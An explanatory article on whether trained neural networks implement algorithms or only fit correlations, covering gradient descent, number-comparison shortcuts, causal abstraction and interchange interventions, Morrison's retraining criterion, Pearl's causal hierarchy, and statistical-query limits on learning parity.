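# Whether machine learning discovers algorithms or merely fits statistical correlations

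## What an algorithm, a correlation and a learned rule are

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to examples. A programmer who builds a spam filter the older way writes rules for spotting spam. A machine learning engineer instead collects thousands of messages that people have already sorted and runs a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a general-purpose formula until its outputs match the sorting. Most of the best-known systems of the past decade, including the language models behind ChatGPT, are neural networks, which are formulas of this kind with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

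Nobody writes down the steps that a trained network follows, so researchers disagree about what the weights contain. Some think training finds algorithms. An algorithm, such as long division, is a finite procedure of definite steps that gives the right output for every input in its stated range. Others think training finds correlation rules, which pick an output because it occurred with certain input features in the training data, as when a spam filter flags every message containing the word "prize". Both can score well on familiar inputs, but a correlation rule can fail when the inputs change.

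### How training works

Suppose the task is to say which of two numbers is larger. Each training example is a pair, such as 482 and 517, together with the right answer, "second". The network starts with random weights and turns the pair into a probability for each answer. A formula called the loss then calculates a penalty, commonly −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the right answer. The penalty is 1.20 if *p* is 0.3, 0.11 if *p* is 0.9, and zero if *p* is 1.

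Next, the training procedure calculates, for every weight, whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight *w* becomes *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and η is a step size that people choose. This is gradient descent, and the computer repeats it over a great many examples. Language models get their basic training in the same way, with the next token of some text as the "right answer". A token is a word, a piece of a word or a few digits.

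The loss depends only on the network's outputs, so two sets of weights that give the same outputs on the training examples have the same loss, even if one stores the answers and the other computes them. Researchers can't tell from a perfect training score which of these the network is doing, so they test generalisation, meaning correct output on inputs that the network did not see in training. A harder test is out-of-distribution generalisation, where the new inputs also differ in kind from the training inputs, for example in length.

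### Three things that people call "the algorithm"

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "algorithm" for different things. Gradient descent is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. People designed it, published it and can explain each step, but we can infer little from that about what it finds.

Running the finished network is also an algorithm in a trivial sense, because the computer carries out a fixed list of multiplications, additions and other simple operations. Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, points out that a trained network and a hand-written program look much alike at this level, since a machine executes both as a sequence of instructions. The differences he finds lie in how people construct, understand and verify them. Someone could follow every multiplication in a network without understanding why it gives the answers it does. The arithmetic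 would also be just as definite if the weights held only a memorised phone book. So the fact that a network runs as an algorithm doesn't settle whether training discovered an algorithm or only fitted correlations.

Researchers disagree about the learned method, which is the procedure, if any, that the weights carry out, described in terms of the task. For example, "Compare the hundreds digits, and if they match, compare the tens" would be a learned method, but "Multiply the input by this grid of 10,000 numbers" would not.

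### A worked example: which number is larger?

Suppose a network trains only on pairs of three-digit numbers. The 900 numbers from 100 to 999 form 809,100 ordered pairs of different numbers. Several quite different methods could produce good answers.

The crudest is a lookup table, a store of input-output pairs. If it holds 10,000 training pairs, it covers a little over 1% of the possible inputs and gives no output for the rest.

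A correlation rule does far better with far less storage. In the training data, the number with the larger first digit is always the larger number, so the network could pick that one and guess when the first digits match. They match in about one pair in nine, so the rule is right on the other eight-ninths and on half of the ties, or about 94% of pairs (8/9 + 1/18 = 17/18). But given 99 and 100, it picks 99, because 9 is larger than 1. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a rule like this, which scores well on the training distribution but fails when the inputs change and the task does not.

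An improved rule moves on to the next digit whenever two digits match. It is right on every three-digit pair, including those the network wasn't trained on, but it still picks 99 over 100.

The method that always works for comparing positive whole numbers starts with the number of digits. The number with more digits is larger. If both have the same number of digits, the method compares them digit by digit from the left, and the number with the larger digit at the first difference is larger.

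| Method | Three-digit pairs | 99 against 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Right on stored pairs only | No answer |
| Larger first digit, guess on ties | About 94% right | Picks 99 |
| Digits from the left, no length check | Always right | Picks 99 |
| Length first, then digits from the left | Always right | Picks 100 |

The last two methods both bring the loss to zero on three-digit data, so no amount of that data can distinguish them. Only a pair of numbers with different numbers of digits can, and the training data contained no such pairs.

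The stated range matters for the winning method too. The rule "more digits means larger" wrongly picks 9.11 as larger than 9.9, a mistake for which language models became well known. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the mistake to how software splits text into tokens. 9.11 often becomes "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9", and 11 is larger than 9. If this explanation is right, a model could make the error even with a sound method for comparing whole numbers, by applying it to the pieces after the decimal point.

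Results from real models are harder to interpret than those in the table. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), researchers gave a model 8,192 examples and asked which of two three-digit numerals was larger. It was right 97% of the time when one number was half the other, but only 68% of the time when the two differed by a fifteenth. An exact digit-by-digit procedure would show no such drop. The researchers compare the pattern to one found in people, who also do worse as numbers get closer. It would fit an approximate sense of size, but it would also roughly fit the first-digit rule. Three-digit numbers that differ by a fifteenth share a first digit about two times in three, if the pairs are spread evenly over the range, so guessing on ties would give about 67%. The match is not exact, because the rule would never miss when one number is half the other. Accuracy figures can rule out a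 method, but often more than one other method remains possible.

### Looking inside a network

Researchers examine the network's internal workings to narrow down the candidates. Current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The model keeps a long list of numbers for each position in the text. In every layer, components called attention heads gather information from other positions, and then simple units called neurons transform that information. The layer adds the results to the list and passes it to the next layer. A circuit is a subset of these components that accounts for the network's behaviour on one task.

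Finding information inside a network is easier than showing that the network uses it. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models which of two numbers is larger, such as 5.7 × 10² or 580. Small open models, with 7 to 8 billion weights, compared numbers in the same notation perfectly but got only 50–70% right on mixed notation, where guessing would get 50%. Two of them almost always chose the second number, whatever its value. Yet a simple classifier trained on the models' internal numbers picked the larger one more than 90% of the time. Yuchi and colleagues warn that such a classifier shows what a network represents, but not whether the network uses it when it answers. After further training on the task, the accuracy of the models' answers rose from 57% to 92% on average.

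An intervention comes closer to showing what a network uses. The researcher changes an internal value while the network runs and checks whether the output changes as it should if the network uses a proposed method. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, which they asked for the maximum of two numbers. They ran it on 60 and 10 and saved some of its internal values. Then they ran it on 3 and 10 and overwrote the corresponding values with the saved ones. The model answered 3. It would have answered 60 if the saved values had carried the answer itself, so they evidently carried the information that the first number was larger.

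From many such interventions Hindupur and colleagues pieced together a procedure, and it is not one that children learn at school:

1. The model represents the size of each number along a direction in its internal space.
2. One attention head copies the first number's size to the position of the second, where the two add together into a shared representation.
3. Neurons in that layer respond to limited ranges of numbers, and some of them compare the two numbers within those ranges.
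4. Neurons in the next layer combine these local comparisons into one overall verdict.

Twelve neurons across two layers make the comparison. When the researchers froze these neurons, interventions on the shared representation had much less effect, which is good evidence that the neurons belong to the circuit.

However, the test pairs were two-digit numbers with different first digits, which the researchers chose so that an intervention would show up in the first digit of the answer. The first-digit rule is always right on such pairs. The case for the richer method therefore depends on evidence about what happened inside the network, and it is difficult to say how much of that evidence is needed to conclude that a network implements an algorithm.

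### Who holds what

Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, is a well-known advocate of treating trained weights as programs. In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy (2025) calls code that people write Software 1.0 and the weights of a neural network Software 2.0. To produce Software 2.0, the engineer assembles the data and runs an optimiser, which produces the weights, instead of writing the program directly. His main example is Tesla's driver-assistance system. As its networks improved, they took over work previously done by hand-written C++ code, such as combining information from different cameras and moments in time, and the team deleted large amounts of that code.

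That is a strong argument that weights can replace code, but a weaker one that they contain the same sort of thing as the code, since a lookup table or a set of shortcuts can also replace a written procedure if the car drives well enough with it. Karpathy doesn't claim otherwise. In the same talk, he cites models ranking 9.11 above 9.9 as a mistake that basically no human would make. Other researchers go further and suppose that training amounts to a search for compact programs that explain the data.

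His account also raises the question of whether training a network counts as invention. On the design view, inventing means working out a method whose steps explain how it reaches the goal, as an algorithm's steps do. An engineer who trains a network until it works has reached the goal but may not have worked out such a method.

A middle view between "algorithm" and "mere correlation" is that networks contain many heuristics, simple partial rules that narrow down or favour answers without guaranteeing the right one. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) calls this a "bag of heuristics" in its subtitle, and sorts individual neurons by the simple numerical patterns they respond to, such as answers within a certain range. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) applies the idea to measurements. The proper way to compare 5 miles with 50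 metres is to convert both to the same unit. A cruder method compares the numbers and the units separately, then combines the results. Here the number favours the metres and the unit favours the miles, so the answer depends on which has more influence. When both favour the same quantity, the cruder method is always right, so it can easily be mistaken for proper conversion.

The middle view makes the original question less of a yes-or-no question. Qwen's local comparisons are also partial rules, each useful only for some numbers, but the neurons that combine them separate larger from smaller almost perfectly on the pairs tested. If partial rules together cover a whole range without gaps, it's hard to say how they fall short of an algorithm, at least within that range.

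Sceptics usually cite Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award largely for his work on reasoning with probabilities. "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting," he said, in a remark that opens Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018). He added in the interview that he was very impressed, because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems. Pearl's argument is about cause and effect, although people often quote the line as if it meant that networks can't learn algorithms.

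Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels. Questions at the lowest level, association, are about how likely *y* is given that we observe *x*, written P(*y*|*x*). Questions at the next level, intervention, are about how likely *y* is if we act to make *x* happen, written P(*y*|do(*x*)). Intervention here refers to acting in the world that the data describe, not to changing values inside a network. The highest level is counterfactuals, such as whether a patient's headache would have gone away without the aspirin. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or higher. For example, a falling barometer is associated with a coming storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one, and readings alone don't show which way the influence runs. Pearl puts deep learning at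 the lowest level because it optimises some property of observed data, and he argues that it stays there however sophisticated that property is.

This is a claim about what information the data contain, and it would hold even if the network had learned a flawless algorithm. Whether a system has learned causes or only correlations is a separate question from whether it has learned an algorithm. Bayesian networks, which Pearl developed, compute the probability of a disease from its symptoms by an explicit procedure, yet he places such calculations at the level of association. Comparing two numbers involves no causes, but a system can do it by shortcut or by algorithm. And a system might answer a causal question correctly by repeating a sentence from a textbook.

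Pearl has since changed his position on language models, for a reason that fits this reading. In an interview with his co-author, Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, he said he had overlooked the possibility that training text would itself contain causal information, so his hierarchy no longer confined such models to its bottom level. He still thought that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and wouldn't carry a solution over to a new problem with the same structure. Later, in The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, he described language models as summarising accounts of the world that people had already written, and said that nobody has yet decoded how they do it. His hierarchy was never meant to explain that learned method.

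The claim that networks only pick up correlations needs a narrower definition of "correlation" before anyone can test it. Any regularity in data is statistical in some sense, including one that an algorithm produced. But if "correlation" means a link between an output and one or a few features of the input, such links don't help with some tasks. One example is predicting the Rudin–Shapiro sequence, a string of two symbols in which each term depends on whether the pair "11" occurs an even or odd number of times in the binary form of its position. The rule is short, but no pairwise or other low-order statistic predicts the next term. Blind guessing gives a loss of one bit per symbol. The model in *Learning to Learn a Language* reduced the loss to 0.04 bits after a million digits, so it must have learned more than simple correlations, though we can't tell from the loss alone whether it learned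 the rule.

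## When a network can be said to implement an algorithm

Researchers need to agree on what it means for a network to carry out a rule before they can find out whether a model has learned one. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, illustrates the problem with a network that learns to turn the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 into the outputs 4, 6, 8 and 10. The network might double the input and then add two (2*x* + 2), add one to the input and then double the sum (2(*x* + 1)), or simply have memorised the four answers.

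### Matching the outputs

The simplest criterion is that a network implements an algorithm if it gives the same outputs as the algorithm, on new inputs as well as familiar ones. This works well for identifying networks that have only memorised their training examples. For example, both formulas turn 7 into 16, while a table of four answers has no entry for 7.

But the criterion can't distinguish between the formulas 2*x* + 2 and 2(*x* + 1), because they are equal for every number. No input can reveal a difference between them, as the inputs 99 and 100 did for the two methods of comparison.

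The difference between 2(*x* + 1) and 2*x* + 2 matters to anyone who wants to repair the network or predict how it will behave when damaged. Suppose a fault makes the intermediate number one too small. If the network adds first, it then doubles the error, so the output is two too small. If it doubles first, the output is only one too small.

### Matching the steps

The standard criterion in philosophy and in research on the inner workings of networks is stricter. A network implements an algorithm only if it has parts that correspond to the algorithm's steps. For example, a network that implements 2(*x* + 1) must have a part that corresponds to *x* + 1.

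One precise account of what "correspond" means here is causal abstraction. This is a mapping from a network's internal states to an algorithm's variables under which interventions on both have matching effects. Researchers test for it as follows:

1. They write the algorithm as a set of variables. For 2(*x* + 1), the input *x* determines an intermediate value *m* = *x* + 1, and *m* determines the output 2*m*.
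2. They propose which part of the network's internal state holds *m*.
3. They run the algorithm on one input and save *m*. Then they run it on another input, overwrite *m* with the saved value and work out the output.
4. They do the same in the network, copying the part of its state that is supposed to hold *m*.
5. They compare the two outputs, and repeat the comparison for many pairs of inputs.

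Researchers call the copying step an interchange intervention. Hindupur and colleagues used the same technique on Qwen. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

Suppose the saved run has the input 4, so *m* is 5. The second run has the input 1, so *m* would normally be 2 and the output 4. Overwriting the 2 with a 5 makes the algorithm output 2 × 5 = 10. If the network also outputs 10, the copied state carries the information that determines the answer. If it still outputs 4, the answer must reach the output by some other route, and the proposed mapping is wrong.

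Computing 2*x* + 2 leads to the same result. Its intermediate value for the input 4 is 8, and 8 + 2 = 10. A memoriser also passes the test if the copied state is the one that records which of the four inputs it received. When the output depends on the input only through a single intermediate value, copying that value always reproduces the answer from the saved run.

A number stored in a network has no fixed units, so reading it directly doesn't settle which of Morrison's two formulas the network uses. If an internal quantity equals *x* + 1, doubling it and subtracting two gives 2*x*, and whoever draws up the mapping decides which of these to call the value. Causal abstraction therefore distinguishes the formulas only if researchers forbid such conversions.

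Interchange interventions are more informative when an algorithm has several intermediate values to mix. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task logically close to Morrison's example. The input is three pairs of items, and the answer is yes if pairs 1 and 2 both match or if pairs 2 and 3 both match. One algorithm checks these two conditions and answers yes if either holds. Another factors out pair 2, which both conditions share. It checks whether pair 2 matches, checks whether pair 1 or pair 3 matches, and answers yes if both checks succeed. The two algorithms always give the same answer.

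Suppose only pair 1 matches in one run and only pair 2 matches in another, so the answer is no in both. If we copy the value for "pair 2 matches" from the second run into the first, both checks in the factored algorithm succeed, and the answer changes to yes. In the unfactored algorithm, both conditions were false in both runs, so copying its intermediate values from one run to the other cannot produce a yes.

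Sutter and colleagues trained some networks specifically to use one algorithm or the other, so they knew which one the test should identify. With simple mappings, the test identified the correct algorithm. In the network trained to use the unfactored algorithm, interchange intervention accuracy was almost perfect for that algorithm and around 75% for the factored one. In the network trained to use the factored algorithm, it was almost perfect for that algorithm and around 65% for the unfactored one.

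### How a mapping can do the algorithm's work

The simplest mapping assigns each variable in the algorithm to particular neurons. This often fails, because training tends to spread information across many neurons that also carry other information. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of items show the same relation, meaning that the items match in both pairs or differ in both. Researchers found no sets of neurons that corresponded to the obvious algorithm, which checks each pair and compares the results. They found the algorithm after rotating the space of neuron values, a linear map that makes each new coordinate a weighted sum of the old ones.

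Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the mapping to be linear, and some small networks do store information in non-linear ways. Sutter and colleagues therefore asked what happens if any mapping is allowed, as long as it is reversible and treats each layer separately. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network, given five conditions:

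- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts and digital images do.
- No layer loses information, so every input produces a distinct internal state.
- At every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

They argue that these conditions are reasonable for real networks, though they acknowledge exceptions.

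The proof works because each input produces a distinct internal state, so the mapping can recover the input from the state and compute the algorithm's intermediate values. When a researcher overwrites one of these values, the mapping can compute the algorithm's new output and pick an internal state that makes the network produce it. The mapping therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only needs a distinct state for each input and a way to produce each answer. The memoriser with four answers is a small example, since it passes every interchange test for 2(*x* + 1) if we label its four internal states 2, 3, 4 and 5.

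A proof that such a mapping exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn mappings from data, using small neural networks as the non-linear ones. On the task with three pairs, these non-linear mappings aligned both algorithms almost perfectly, even with networks they had trained to use only one of the algorithms. The differences found with linear mappings disappeared.

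Further experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models. In a typical test sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The candidate algorithm checks which of the two names appears again as the giver and outputs the other. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task, but non-linear mappings also aligned the algorithm with smaller models that hadn't. The mappings even reached perfect accuracy on models whose weights were still random. The theorem doesn't cover models that can't do the task, so these results suggest the problem is worse than the proof alone shows.

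In the main experiment, the sentences used to fit the mapping and those used to test it shared names. When the researchers used separate sets of names, they could no longer align the algorithm with the random 410-million-weight model. With the trained model, the non-linear mapping still worked perfectly and the linear one fairly well. The random model's apparent success in the main experiment probably came from what the mapping had learned about particular names.

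That suggests trusting a mapping only if it works on new inputs, though success on new inputs of the same kind isn't enough. On the task with three pairs, the non-linear mappings aligned both algorithms on held-out test inputs.

### Implementation without explanation

The theorem resembles an older argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a computation requires only a mapping from physical states to computational ones, then far too many objects implement far too many computations. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. Causal abstraction makes that requirement precise, but the theorem shows that networks can still meet it for too many algorithms.

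Geiger and colleagues, who defend causal abstraction as an account of implementation, largely accept this result. If a mapping exists, a researcher can, at least in principle, use it to control the network in the algorithm's terms. They are inclined to call that implementation even when the mapping is strange, but they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much.

They illustrate this with the task of judging whether two pairs show the same relation. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. Their circuit checks the first pair, then computes the final answer directly from all four items, without ever checking the second pair on its own. A mapping can still recover the second pair's value, because it must be the same as the first pair's if the final answer is yes and the opposite if the answer is no. On the permissive definition, the circuit therefore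 implements the obvious algorithm, but many people would hesitate to say it represents whether the second pair matches.

Geiger and colleagues think this hesitation is about what makes a good explanation. We usually want to explain the outputs we have already seen and also predict what a system will do with unfamiliar inputs or after further training. Suppose a child uses the obvious algorithm to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If she can tell up from down, she should also manage when arrows replace the faces, because the arrows can feed into the same internal check. We have little reason to expect this if the supposed check exists only under a contrived mapping.

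Restricting the mapping can therefore make a claim of implementation useful for prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others, who used only linear mappings to locate variables inside language models. These variables helped them predict whether a model would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers after the currency changes. A restriction also means the claim can be false, as the comparison of the factored and unfactored algorithms shows.

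It's harder to say which restriction is right. Sutter and colleagues found that the accuracy of linear mappings roughly followed the 410-million-weight model's own progress on the names task during training, which makes linear mappings look sensible, but they admit they can't justify that intuition formally. Linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have been supplying part of the answer.

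We also can't count on bad mappings being hard to find. Geiger and colleagues write that multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn the mappings that the theorem requires. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, that was true for one algorithm, where accuracy stayed near 50%, but the mappings for most of the others were learnable.

### How quickly the network learns something else

Geiger and colleagues want an explanation to predict, among other things, the effects of further training. Morrison bases his whole criterion on further training. He proposes that how quickly a network learns related mappings from inputs to outputs determines whether it implements an algorithm. He doubts that looking for matching parts will achieve much, because by 2024 researchers had found them for only a few circuits in a few networks, such as the small ones trained on modular addition.

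Two such mappings are enough to show how this works:

| Input | 2*x* + 2 (already learned) | 4*x* + 2 | 4*x* + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| 4 | 10 | 18 | 20 |

Morrison suggests thinking of an algorithm's constants as knobs that training has to turn. A network that implements 2*x* + 2 needs one adjustment to reach 4*x* + 2, because only the multiplier changes, and two to reach 4*x* + 4. A network that implements 2(*x* + 1) needs one adjustment to reach 4*x* + 4, which is 4(*x* + 1), but two to reach 4*x* + 2, which it has to compute as 4(*x* + ½). A network that has memorised the answers has to change four of them in either case, so it should learn neither mapping faster than the other.

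Morrison tried this on two small networks with the same design but different random starting weights. Each had one input, three intermediate layers of eight, four and eight neurons, and one output. He trained both on 2*x* + 2 until the loss fell below 0.1, then retrained them on six variants. Three changed only the multiplier, beginning with 4*x* + 2 and 8*x* + 2, and three changed both constants together, beginning with 4*x* + 4 and 8*x* + 8. (The paper gives the largest multiplier as 12 in one place and 16 in another.) The first network was faster on the variants that changed both constants, and the second was faster on those that changed only the multiplier. He concludes that the first doesn't implement 2*x* + 2 but might implement 2(*x* + 1), and that the second doesn't implement 2(*x* + 1) but might implement 2*x* + 2.

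So two networks that had learned the same small task differed in a way that their outputs on it didn't reveal, but it's less clear that their algorithms differed. The outputs of 4*x* + 4 are exactly twice those of 2*x* + 2, and those of 8*x* + 8 and the largest variant are also exact multiples. Training can double a network's output by doubling the weights and any constant term in its final layer, whatever the earlier layers do. Even a network that had only memorised the original task might therefore learn these variants quickly.

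The second network's result also has a simple alternative explanation. Over the four inputs, the outputs of 4*x* + 2 are on average 5 away from the ones it had already learned, while those of 4*x* + 4 are 7 away, so 4*x* + 2 may have been easier to learn because it required a smaller change in outputs. Retraining some networks known to have memorised their answers would help to show how much these effects matter.

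Morrison's definition also makes a network's algorithm depend partly on its learning rule, which he calls surprising. Two networks with identical weights could implement different algorithms if their learning rules differed. That seems odd if an algorithm is a sequence of steps the network is carrying out now. Morrison argues that this is less objectionable than it seems, and the criterion can be used to answer a practical question about how a network will adapt. He also reports applying it to image classifiers. *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, a later project by Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters, takes up the same approach for cognitive science, where researchers use algorithms to explain abilities such as planning and categorisation.

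### Whether to look for an algorithm at all

Morrison names Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, and Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, among those who deny that we can understand neural networks in terms of algorithms. Lillicrap and Kording argue that a short program can specify a network's design and training procedure, but the trained network may have millions of weights and no comparably short description. It may therefore be easier to understand what produced the network than to understand the network itself. Cao and Yamins argue that we can make a network intelligible by showing how the demands of its task and the limits of its design led it to work as it does.

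This would explain why researchers so rarely find parts that match the steps of a tidy algorithm. If a network does arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, there may be no tidy algorithm to find. But an account of training leaves some things unexplained. Morrison's two networks had the same design, data and training procedure, yet they responded differently to retraining, and what they had in common can't explain the difference.

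Failing to find an algorithm in a neural network also doesn't show that there is none, because the search methods may miss it. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods that neuroscientists use on brains to a simulated microprocessor, which people had designed and already understood. The methods found patterns but didn't recover how the chip processes information.

Applied without limits, this argument would make the claim that networks contain algorithms untestable, because defenders could blame every failed search on the method. The alignment theorem creates the opposite problem, since a search with unrestricted mappings can always succeed. If researchers counted such successes as evidence and also blamed failures on the method, no result could count against the claim.

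An experiment can refute a claim that specifies the algorithm, its location in the network and the form of the mapping, unlike the claim that a network contains some algorithm somewhere. For example, the 75% result counts strongly against the claim that the network trained to use the unfactored algorithm uses the factored one in its second layer under a linear mapping. Researchers can also check their methods on systems they already understand, as Jonas and Kording did with the chip. If a method reliably finds algorithms in networks built to contain them, its failure to find one in another network is evidence that the network doesn't contain an algorithm of the kinds the method can detect.

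The comparison with the chip is also limited, because researchers knew in advance that the chip had a design, but they don't know whether a trained network contains a comparable procedure. The microprocessor study weakens one reason to doubt that a network contains such a procedure, but it is not evidence that one exists.

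## What theory says about learning from correlations

Learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies what a learner can find in data and how much work it takes. It has an exact version of the claim that machine learning only picks up correlations. In the 1990s, Michael Kearns defined a kind of learner that uses only approximate averages over the data, not individual examples. Theorists have since proved that such a learner can't find some very simple algorithms in a reasonable time. Neural networks come close to being learners of this kind.

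### Statistical queries

Kearns's learner makes statistical queries instead of seeing individual examples. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, defines a query as a function of an input and its label, together with a tolerance τ. The reply is any number within τ of the function's true average. For example, a learner building a spam filter might query the share of all messages that contain the word "prize" and are spam. If the true share is 3% and the tolerance is one percentage point, the reply can be anything from 2% to 4%.

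Kearns wanted a way to design learning methods that tolerate errors in the data. A few wrong labels can mislead a learner that relies on single examples, but they shift an average only slightly. The learner can correct for that shift if the error rate is known.

These averages amount to correlations. Reyzin cites a result by Bshouty and Feldman that, when the distribution of inputs is fixed, any statistical query breaks down into two averages that ignore the labels and two correlations between the label and some function of the input. That function can be as complicated as the learner can compute, and can depend on every word of a message at once. A limit on statistical queries is therefore a strong result, because it covers far more than links between the label and one or two features.

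### Why parity defeats them

Suppose each input is a string of 50 random bits, and the answer is whether bits 3, 17 and 41 contain an odd number of ones. This parity function is trivial to compute if you know which bits matter, but the learner has to find them.

If each 0 is written as +1 and each 1 as −1, the answer is the product of the three relevant bits, which is −1 when the number of ones is odd. Suppose the learner guesses bits 3 and 17. Multiplying their product by the answer cancels both bits and leaves bit 41, which is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so the correlation between the guess and the answer is exactly zero. It is also zero for bits 3, 17 and 20, and for every other subset except the right one. A wrong guess therefore gives the learner no feedback about which of its bits were right, as Barak, Edelman and colleagues point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*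 (2022).

A learner that tries one subset at a time has 19,600 subsets of three bits to check. If the relevant subset can be any size, there are 2⁵⁰ possible subsets, or about 1.1 quadrillion.

A well-chosen query can test many subsets at once, because a single function can correlate slightly with many parities. But the squares of those correlations add up to at most 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, a reply of zero therefore rules out at most 100 subsets, so the learner still needs at least 196 queries for three bits out of 50 and about 11 trillion for a subset of any size. A smaller tolerance lets each query rule out more subsets, but it also requires more data, because estimating an average to within τ takes on the order of 1/τ² examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general result that learning arbitrary parities takes either exponentially many queries or an exponentially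 small tolerance.

The data contain more than enough information to do better. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets, so 20 examples would usually leave only the right one out of 19,600. Finding it efficiently is difficult, but a classic method can do so if the labels contain no errors.

### What Gaussian elimination does differently

Each example is an equation about the unknown subset. Suppose there are three bits, and let *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ be 1 if the corresponding bit matters and 0 if it doesn't. We record only whether each total is odd (1) or even (0).

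1. The input 110 has the answer "odd", so *s*₁ + *s*₂ = 1.
2. The input 011 also has the answer "odd", so *s*₂ + *s*₃ = 1.
3. The input 111 has the answer "even", so *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ = 0.
4. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives *s*₃ = 1. The second equation then gives *s*₂ = 0, and the first gives *s*₁ = 1.

So bits 1 and 3 matter. This method is Gaussian elimination, the standard school method for solving simultaneous equations. For 50 bits, it needs 50 independent equations, and slightly more than 50 random examples are usually enough to provide them, whatever the size of the subset. It works because it combines individual examples, which a learner restricted to averages can't do.

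*The subset parity learning problem* emphasises that statistical queries provably fail here, without any unproven assumption about which problems are hard for computers, even though an efficient method for the same problem exists.

According to *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Clique* (2012), researchers had found statistical-query versions of every known learning technique except Gaussian elimination. So if "learning from correlations" means learning by statistical queries, it describes nearly all of machine learning, including methods that few people would call shallow.

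It is also fragile, because a single wrong equation can spoil the solution. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the chance that 50 equations are all correct is about one in 200. The best general method that Reyzin reports for noisy parity, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, takes time 2^O(*n*/log *n*) for *n* bits, only a little better than exponential. Most researchers believe no efficient method exists. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* used the Blum, Kalai and Wasserman method to give the first example of a problem that a learner can solve efficiently from noisy examples but not from statistical queries. The example is rather artificial, though, and for noisy data in general, restricting a learner to averages may limit it less than the noiseless case suggests.

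The limit also applies only to how a learner finds its answer. A statistical-query learner that happens to try bits 3, 17 and 41 gets a correlation of 1 and can then output the parity rule, which is right on every input. So learning from correlations doesn't imply learning a correlation rule, though people often confuse the two when they argue about neural networks.

### How far the limit applies to gradient descent

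At each training step, gradient descent computes a gradient for every weight by averaging a quantity over a batch of examples. That quantity depends only on the input, its label and the current weights, so each gradient is the answer to a statistical query. If the gradients also contain a fixed amount of noise, the lower bound applies directly. Barak and colleagues explain that gradient descent on a network of any design then needs at least *n*^Ω(*k*) steps to learn a parity of *k* bits out of *n*, where the exponent grows at least in proportion to *k*. *LLM-ERM* (2025) points out that some functions, including parities, have very short programs, but gradient-based training can need exponentially many examples to learn them.

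Networks can still learn small parities. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on parities of two, three or four bits out of 10, 20 or 30, and varied the loss function, the random starting weights and the batch size. The networks included ordinary ones with one hidden layer and some with a single specially designed neuron. For every combination, at least one step size produced perfect accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps in at least five of 25 attempts. Simple transformers also succeeded, though less reliably with small batches. Various networks also learned parities of three bits out of 50.

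In most of these runs, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. The timing doesn't fit random guessing of subsets, even though the sudden rise resembles it. Random guessing would sometimes succeed almost immediately, and the researchers saw no such early successes in a million trials. The time taken depended mostly on the starting weights and very little on which examples the network saw.

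Their explanation is that the gradient contains a faint signal from the start. Suppose there are five bits, two of which matter, and one neuron that outputs their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Every weight starts at 1, and the loss falls when the output has the same sign as the answer. Averaged over all 32 inputs, the first step of size η raises the weights on the two relevant bits by 0.1875η and lowers the other three by 0.0625η. The weights separate even though no single bit correlates with the answer, because the gradient for each bit also depends on whether the neuron is active, which depends on all five bits. In effect, the gradient is one of the cleverer queries that test many subsets at once.

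The signal shrinks quickly as the problem grows. In the case Barak and colleagues analyse, detecting it takes roughly *n*^(*k*−1) examples, so with 50 bits, each extra relevant bit requires about 50 times as many examples. They proved that training succeeds for networks with one hidden layer, given particular starting weights and very large batches, but showed only by experiment that it succeeds with small batches and ordinary starting weights. Training times for larger *n* also grew faster than the small cases had suggested.

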